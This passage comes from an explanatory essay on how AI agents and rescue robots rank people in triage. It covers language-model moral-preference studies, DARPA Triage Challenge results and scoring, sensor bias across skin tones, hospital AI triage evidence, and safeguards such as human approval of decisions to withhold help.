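Naming the country in the prompt made no difference to tau on average, and asking the model to reason step by step lowered it to −0.079. When the prompt also included examples of local tendencies, tau rose to 0.319. Ng and Kasneci had matched those examples to the Moral Machine results, so the improvement partly shows that models can follow a hint. For group size, however, the models tracked national differences less often with the examples than before.

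The study had only one scenario for each combination of setting and trait, so a scenario's details could affect the choice as much as the trait did. In Chinese, the models mostly favoured the child over the grandparent but the older welfare applicant over the younger one. The older applicant has chronic needs and the younger one is only out of work, so the models may have been responding to need rather than age. Ng and Kasneci also had to assume that national differences in views about deaths in car crashes, recorded in 2016 and 2017, also apply to therapy sessions and train tickets.

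### Human and model choices about a kidney

Dickerson and colleagues compared models with people on a medical choice. In one experiment, 289 people compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 pairs. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but many models did the reverse.

People also made exceptions. They tended to favour the young, but might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the one who rarely drank. A model with such a strict rule can match most people's choices when patients differ only in age, only in drinking or only in health, and still choose differently when these factors conflict.

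Other tests confirmed that agreement on easy cases is weak evidence that a model shares people's priorities. The models made the same choice as people when more than 90% of people agreed, but most models often chose the minority option when people were divided. These models gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain, and less to how long the patient had been waiting.

The models rarely declined to choose, whether the third option was a coin toss, "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". Training on 3,960 decisions by 132 people raised the share of human choices that Qwen 3 14B predicted correctly from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree. When a coin toss was allowed, the trained models began to use it, but more than 60% of their tosses came in cases where people had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases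 where people had tossed a coin.

Dickerson and colleagues argue that a model should reflect the range of human judgements as well as the majority view. That is a good aim for a model that advises a committee, which needs to know when reasonable people disagree, but a strange one for an agent that allocates kidneys. If 83% of people would choose one patient and 17% the other, an agent that copied this split would give the kidney to the second patient in about one in six identical cases. A vote about who deserves a kidney is a poor way to set these odds, especially if some of the 17% voted out of dislike for drinkers, though a supporter could call the result a weighted lottery that respects the minority view.

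### Rights as limits on both

The Moral Machine results show the danger of relying on popular preference. People in all four countries leaned towards sparing those of higher status, so by their standard GPT-4o was right to choose the celebrity and wrong to choose the homeless patient. Few hospitals would want a robot that followed these preferences. Ng and Kasneci treat the data as a description of public opinion, warn that it may reflect existing power structures, and say that anti-discrimination law can override it.

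Fixed rights protect people who would lose every vote. Without such rights, a local majority or the surgeon on duty could set aside a disabled patient's claim to equal treatment. Rights are also public and change slowly, so a patient who loses out can check the decision against them. Germany's constitutional court and the American civil rights settlements both limit what doctors may consider, regardless of what doctors or voters prefer.

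However, rights are often compatible with more than one ranking. Taurek and Parfit both started from equal concern for each person, but Taurek would toss a coin and Parfit would save the larger group. People also disagree about what a right requires, as in the German dispute over comparing patients' chances of survival. Someone has to settle such disputes, which again raises the question of who should decide.

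### What a forced choice leaves out

Most of these tests allow only two answers, but in practice the care robot might divide the session between the three residents and the one, ask a nurse, or find out whether the homeless patient has another appointment tomorrow. A forced choice doesn't show whether an agent would have looked for a better solution. The tester should run each case twice, first with only the two options and then with the freedom to ask questions, share the help, draw lots or hand the decision to a human. DARPA asked its developers to explain how their systems would handle open-ended answers by the end of Phase 2.

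A tester also learns little from a forced choice about how strong a preference is. If the companion robot picks the child in all 100 runs, it may give her distress ten times the weight of her grandfather's or only slightly more. To find out, the tester can keep the child's distress at one hour and lengthen the grandfather's until the robot switches to him. If it switches at four hours, it treats one hour of her distress as roughly equal to four hours of his. A family or a care home can then discuss whether that ratio is right.

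Finally, people may not do what they say they would. McVay and colleagues checked this by measuring medics' attributes with written questions and then putting the medics in a more realistic triage scene in virtual reality. The answers predicted the order in which the medics treated casualties, whom they evacuated and how they tagged them. The evaluators do not say how strong these effects were, and the medics were in no real danger. Neither Ng and Kasneci nor Dickerson and colleagues ran such a check on their models. A model that picks the homeless patient in a written question might still send a robot to the chief executive when planning the robot's movements.

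### Using the three standards together

The three standards conflict less if each applies to a different question. Rights are best suited to deciding which facts may count, because majorities and experts are most likely to be prejudiced about that. The population has the best claim to decide how much each of those facts should matter, preferably through a policy it has debated, since a poll records first reactions. Experts are best placed to apply that policy to cases the public did not foresee.

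| Question | Standard | Test | The agent fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| May this fact affect the ranking? | Rights and local law | Swap the fact and keep the need the same | The ranking shifts consistently |
| How much should numbers, age or waiting time weigh? | A policy adopted by or for the people served | Change the stakes until the choice switches | The ratio is far from the adopted one |
| What should happen when the policy is silent? | Experienced staff, several of them | Compare the agent's choices with theirs, without labels | It often makes choices that none of the staff would accept |

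The tester should write down the standard for each case before running it. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to call the agent's choice "expert" when it matches the doctors' and "democratic" when it matches the public's.

This division also explains why the same choice can be acceptable in one place and not in another. A family may tell its own robot to comfort the child first, since its decision affects only its own members. A welfare office serves strangers, so its robot should compare the two applicants' needs and ignore that one of them is young. If their needs are equal and the office has no rule for ties, the robot should draw lots or call a member of staff.

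## Moving from written cases to field trials and real use

Every test so far has given the agent a description of the people who need help. In a real emergency, the agent has to find those people and assess their condition before it can rank them. Mistakes at that stage can put some people last even if the agent's priorities are sound.

### People the agent never finds

A robot cannot rank a casualty it has not found. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage*, describe robots that searched two mock disasters for 20 casualties and missed one. A written test would have given the software a description of that person.

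Robots probably miss some kinds of people more often than others. In the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, the engineer Josh Gaus explains that robots overlook casualties who differ from their training data, such as people half-buried in rubble or missing a limb. The most badly injured may therefore be among the hardest to detect, as may people who lost a limb years earlier.

*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that maps casualties from above and ground robots that drive to each one for a closer look. If the drone detects a person within 2 metres of a known casualty, the software treats them as the same person, so that repeated passes don't fill the map with duplicates. But this rule could also leave a child lying beside her mother off the map.

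People who can call for help have an advantage. The 2026 final of the DARPA Triage Challenge simulated a tornado at an open-air market, and Violante reports that some of the 54 casualties walked around asking for help while others were trapped in basements or slumped in cars. A robot that responded to every call for help would spend its first minutes on people who can walk. The same problem arises in the shopping mall, where Alice and Bob could both ask for help, but a customer who cannot speak might never enter the robot's queue.

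Travel time matters too. Suppose two people in an office building have the same wound, and two minutes of treatment would raise either one's chance of survival by 0.30. One reached the lobby before collapsing and is a minute away from the robot. The other uses a wheelchair and is stuck on the third floor, eight minutes away, because the lifts have stopped. Counting travel, going to the lobby adds 0.10 to a patient's chance of survival per minute of the robot's time, and going upstairs adds 0.03. Going to the lobby first is defensible, since time spent travelling delays help for everyone who is waiting. However, wheelchair users will often be the ones left upstairs when the lifts stop, so, like the southerners on Taurek's island, they could reasonably ask for a second robot.

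### Sensors that read some bodies less well

Several teams in the challenge measured heart rate with an ordinary colour camera. Each heartbeat sends blood through the skin, and blood absorbs green light, so the skin changes colour very slightly with the pulse. Hughes and colleagues' robot films a person for ten seconds, picks out the skin by its colour, extracts the pulse signal from about 300 frames, and filters out rhythms that are too fast or too slow to be a heartbeat.

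*Diverse R-PPG* (2020) notes that the accuracy of such methods varied with lighting, movement and skin tone, and that their datasets represented skin tones and genders unevenly. Newer methods may do better, but a robot that picks out skin by its colour can also fail at that step. If the software's colour limits exclude some dark skin, it discards the signal from that skin before measuring it.

Invented figures show how this could affect a ranking. Suppose 100 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned casualties cannot walk and have a heart rate of 120, with no other danger sign. The MITT makes all of them P1. Suppose also that the camera gets a reading from 95 people in the first group and 80 in the second, and that the software treats a failed reading as normal. The software would then rank 5 light-skinned people and 20 dark-skinned people too low, although it has no data on race and applies the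 same rule to everyone. A paired swap test on written cases would miss the fault, because a written case already states the heart rate.

Treating every failed reading as an emergency would instead move more dark-skinned people with normal pulses up to P1. It is better to mark the reading as unknown and try another sensor. Hughes and colleagues added a radar that can estimate heart rate and breathing. Its readings do not depend on skin colour, but a tester would still have to check whether it works equally well on large and small bodies.

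Such a check needs a trustworthy measurement to compare with the robot's. In the challenge, actors wore chest sensors that recorded their true heart and breathing rates, according to DARPA. A hospital or rescue service could do the same and compare the robot's errors by skin tone, age and body size. It would need about 75 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 95% and 80% accuracy, so one mock disaster with 50 casualties is too small.

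A camera cannot see some injuries at all. A participant in Tech Briefs' *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions* points out that a medic will roll a casualty over and feel for blood on their back, which the robots don't do.

### Filling gaps by inference

Rusiecki and colleagues had their robots infer what the sensors could not measure. They worked with three emergency medicine experts to build a Bayesian network, a model that links findings by probabilities. For example, the experts said that losing a leg almost always causes severe bleeding, so a robot that detects an amputation can infer bleeding that its camera missed.

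The robots had nine findings to report for each of the 20 casualties, or 180 in total. Without the network, they reported 55 and got 25 right. With it, they reported 171 and got 96 right, which raised the share of all findings they got right from 14% to 53%. The number of wrong answers also rose, from 30 to 75. That year's contest did not penalize wrong answers, but in a real disaster a medic might act on them.

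The robots' sensors produced no reports about head wounds, yet the network got 15 of 19 right. It may have inferred the answers skilfully from other signs, or most of the casualties may have had no head wound and the network usually answered "normal".

An inferred finding describes what is typical of similar casualties, so it will be wrong most often for people with unusual injuries. The robot should therefore show the medic which findings it measured and which it inferred.

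### Three years of the DARPA Triage Challenge

DARPA's In the Moment programme studies whether medics will delegate decisions to software. The Triage Challenge tests an earlier step, whether drones and ground robots can find casualties and assess them without contact. The first contest, in 2024, was held in daylight, with casualties spaced well apart. In 2025 DARPA added darkness, smoke and people partly or completely buried under rubble.

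The scoring for 2025 is in DARPA's *Systems Competition*. A team got 5 points for locating a casualty, and up to 3 more for doing so early. It got 4 points for correctly reporting whether the person had severe bleeding and lost 2 for a wrong answer. Breathing distress earned the same, and heart rate, wounds and alertness earned less. These are the six highest totals:

| Team | Ambush (night) | Plane crash (day) | Total |
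|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 192 | 536 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 247 | 383 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 279 | 267 | 546 |
| PRONTO | 162 | 321 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 278 | 109 | 387 |
| Chiron | 181 | 176 | 357 |

DART won easily overall but came fourth at night, while UAS-DTU came second at night and sixth by day. A rescue service that expects to work at night would choose badly if it relied on the overall scores.

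The scoring treated missing a severe bleed and reporting one that wasn't there as equally bad, a ratio of 1. That ratio is very low for an injury that can kill within minutes. If a blank answer scored nothing, the rules also rewarded guessing over admitting ignorance, because a team with no idea whether someone was bleeding could toss a coin and gain 1 point on average.

The November 2026 final had two parts, described in DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*. The first tested separate skills at four "gates":

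- finding casualties within 15 minutes
- picking out the severely injured within 5 minutes, with their positions already known
- reporting injuries, alertness and evacuation priority
- measuring heart rate and breathing

In the second part, robots worked with human medics. DARPA's plan was for the medics to enter five minutes after the robots and to review the robots' findings before starting triage. Five measures made up the score:

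| Weight | Measure |
|---|---|
| 25% | Rapid location: how quickly and accurately the machines locate casualties before they die |
| 25% | Rapid triage: how quickly and accurately the machines classify them before they die |
| 20% | Casualties treated: the share of severely injured people whom medics treat before they die |
| 15% | Evacuation priority: whether the team ranks people correctly for evacuation after assessment and treatment |
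| 15% | Evacuation bonus: whether it correctly identifies those who should leave on the first vehicles |

DARPA's official list of winners confirms the press reports. The University of Maryland's RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize for the "most lives saved" in the part with medics, and DART came second. But DART won three of the four gates, and RoboScout won only the vital signs gate.

The team with the best separate skills therefore did not do best alongside people. RoboScout may have benefited from practice. *UMD’s Team RoboScout Delivers Again* reports that it was one of four teams that tried out their robots with US Army medics in 2025. The medics followed the casualties on a phone app and could talk to the robots through speakers and microphones. RoboScout also won an award that year for finding the most casualties. However, DARPA's list gives no scores for the final, so the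 margin may have been small.

### The values in the final's scoring

Half of the score rewarded fast and accurate work by the machines, and only a fifth rewarded treating severely injured people in time. Two invented teams show what that means:

| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid location | 90 | 75 |
| Rapid triage | 90 | 75 |
| Casualties treated | 60 | 90 |
| Evacuation priority | 70 | 75 |
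| Evacuation bonus | 70 | 75 |
| Weighted score | 78 | 78 |

The teams tie, although Team A's medics reach only 60% of the severely injured in time and Team B's reach 90%. Most patients would prefer Team B.

DARPA also gave 15 extra points to teams whose machines ran autonomously for at least 60% of the scenario. If it added these to a total out of 100, autonomy was worth as much as treating another 75% of the severely injured. This makes sense for a contest meant to develop machines that need few operators, but a hospital that copied the weights would be adopting an engineering goal as a medical one.

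The measures treat all severely injured people alike, a value judgement Parfit would share. They don't score comfort given to people who are past saving (expectant casualties), so a team could ignore all of them without losing points.

Even a perfect score would not show that a system ranks people fairly. The published measures combine all casualties, so a robot could do well while regularly missing people with dark skin or people who don't speak English. The scores also don't show what a robot would do when two people have equal claims to help, because the contest rewarded teams for matching an answer key.

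### Evidence from hospitals

Hospital tools have the advantage of using measurements that staff have already taken. In the challenge's data competition, software used the records of trauma patients to predict who would need treatments such as blood or a breathing tube. Nine teams competed in 2025, and DARPA reports how many passed 60%, 70% and 80% in balanced accuracy, which averages a team's accuracy on patients who needed a treatment and on those who didn't. When the teams had only vital signs, as a robot at a disaster scene usually will, none passed 80% for five of the six kinds of treatment. When they also had details of injuries, laboratory results and drugs, at least one team passed 80% for every kind.

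Ashour and El-Banna (2026), whose review pooled four studies of AI triage in adults, also report four direct comparisons with conventional triage. AI did better in all four, by 0.065 to 0.120 on the scale from 0.5 to 1. They estimate that in 10,000 emergency department visits, AI could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more unnecessary escalations. If the low ends of the two ranges occur together, and so do the high ends, there would be three or four more unnecessary escalations for each additional illness caught. A hospital should accept that trade-off if it considers a missed illness 10 times as bad as an unnecessary escalation, but not if it considers it only twice as bad.

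Those numbers and the review's findings about fairness between groups come from a model with assumed disease rates and thresholds, so the review can't show whether AI triage has narrowed or widened any gap among real patients. Many of the studies also didn't test whether predicted risks matched actual ones, or whether the tool worked at another hospital.

The study by Taylor and colleagues, summarised by Xi (2026) in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, provides more direct evidence. Nurses used the tool on actual arrivals, and both accuracy and speed improved. This is good evidence for giving nurses such a tool but weak evidence for replacing them with it, because the nurses and the tool may have caught some of each other's mistakes. The tool can also make things worse for one group of patients even when the average improves.

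### Safeguards, from the priority rule to the next update

Ng proposes a procedure for robots that must keep some people waiting, using the example of the station robot with a tourist and a distressed traveller. The procedure has not been tried on users, but it covers several safeguards that any deployment needs.

First, the organisation that answers to the people the robot serves, such as the station, the hospital or the fire service, should set the priority rule. Otherwise, the robot will follow the supplier's default or the language model's tendencies, either of which can change without notice. For medical use, the organisation should adopt and publish a local protocol, a rule for ties and a cost ratio.

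The organisation then approves a short menu of modes, such as serving urgent needs first or following queue order, with no discriminatory options. Authorised staff pick a mode for a shift or a location, and the system limits how often they can switch. A fixed menu prevents users from choosing ratings that favour themselves, as users of the mall robot can. No menu fits every case, so staff should be able to take over a single decision, as long as they record why.

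People also need to know which rule is in force. When Ng's robot turns to the distressed traveller, it tells the tourist that urgent needs come first and that it will return to him next. Otherwise, he couldn't tell whether the robot was following a policy, malfunctioning or showing prejudice. Travellers who know the rule may exaggerate their distress, but regular users would work out a secret rule anyway, and secrecy would disadvantage only newcomers. At a disaster scene nobody has time for explanations, so the service should publish its rule beforehand.

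The tourist can object by pressing a button, saying a set phrase or contacting an operator. He gets a short explanation and can ask for a member of staff, but the mode stays the same. If objecting moved people up automatically, confident people would gain at the expense of shy ones. An objection should instead make the robot or the staff check the facts again, because the tourist may want directions to reach his child, who is alone on another platform.

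Ng acknowledges that some people will find it harder than others to object. An unconscious patient can't, so relatives, bystanders and nurses should be able to object on someone else's behalf. The organisation can also record who objects and whose objections succeed. If nearly all successful objections come from fluent speakers of the local language, the procedure is unfair.

A human should decide whenever the agent proposes to withhold help altogether, including when it proposes to mark someone as dead or expectant, leave a known casualty unvisited, or take a device away from a patient. Ten Second Triage already allows only registered health professionals, not police officers, to declare death, and there is even less reason to trust that judgement to a robot that can't examine someone's back.

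Logs let reviewers reconstruct what happened. Ng would record the active mode, each person the robot kept waiting, and any objection and how it ended. A triage robot should also record every sensor reading, which findings it inferred, which readings failed, and who approved what. But a log can't include people the robot never detected, so after each emergency or drill, somebody has to compare the log with an independent list of everyone who was there.

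The last safeguard is to repeat the tests after every update. The robots of Hughes and colleagues and Rusiecki and colleagues have interchangeable parts, so engineers can replace a pulse detector without touching the rest. But a new detector that reads some skin tones badly will change the ranking even if the ranking software stays the same. The organisation should therefore rerun the written tests and a small field test on the complete system. The field test should include darkness, people lying close together and people who don't answer.

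### Whether a human should approve each decision

One reason to require human approval is that the machine may have missed a wound or inferred a finding that a person could disprove at a glance. A software fault could also repeat the same mistake at every scene in the country on the same day, whereas a tired medic's mistakes are limited to one scene. Requiring approval also means that if a decision kills someone, the family can demand an explanation from a person who could have decided otherwise. *ATRACT* (2026) describes a drone system for assessing battlefield casualties, with human oversight built in as a condition of trust.

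The main argument against requiring human approval is the time it takes. If a medic took 20 seconds to approve the rank of each of the 54 casualties in DARPA's final, she would spend 18 minutes on approvals instead of treatment. Uncontrolled bleeding is the leading cause of death among casualties who could have survived, according to a DARPA request for proposals quoted in *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties* (Peck, 2026). The agency wants robots that can form a tourniquet around a limb by themselves, and making one wait for permission while someone bleeds would defeat its purpose.

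Approval can also become a formality. A medic who has seen 50 correct recommendations may approve the next one without reading it. Ng warns that people may come to trust a robot's mode too readily, and that a person with only limited control over a machine can end up being blamed for what it does.

A reasonable compromise is to require approval only for withholding help. The robot could then rank people, guide medics to them and press on wounds under a protocol that humans approved in advance. If it proposed classifying 4 of the 54 casualties as beyond help, the medic would need 80 seconds to review those cases. If she didn't answer, the robot would leave those people in the red category, as responders using SALT are supposed to do when unsure of someone's chances. Treating some of them would then take time that could have saved others.

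Putting people in order differs from marking some as beyond help, because an order can change as soon as a medic arrives or a reading improves, while people marked as beyond help may never get a second look. This difference is large enough to justify 80 seconds, though probably not 18 minutes. The distinction is artificial when many people have only minutes to live, because sending the only robot to one person withholds it from everyone else.

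Drills can show whether requiring a medic's approval protects casualties. The service can plant wrong recommendations, such as a grey tag on a casualty with a treatable wound, and count how many the medics reject. If the medics approve most of them, the service should change what they see before they answer, for instance by showing a live picture of the casualty and hiding the robot's recommendation until they have made their own.
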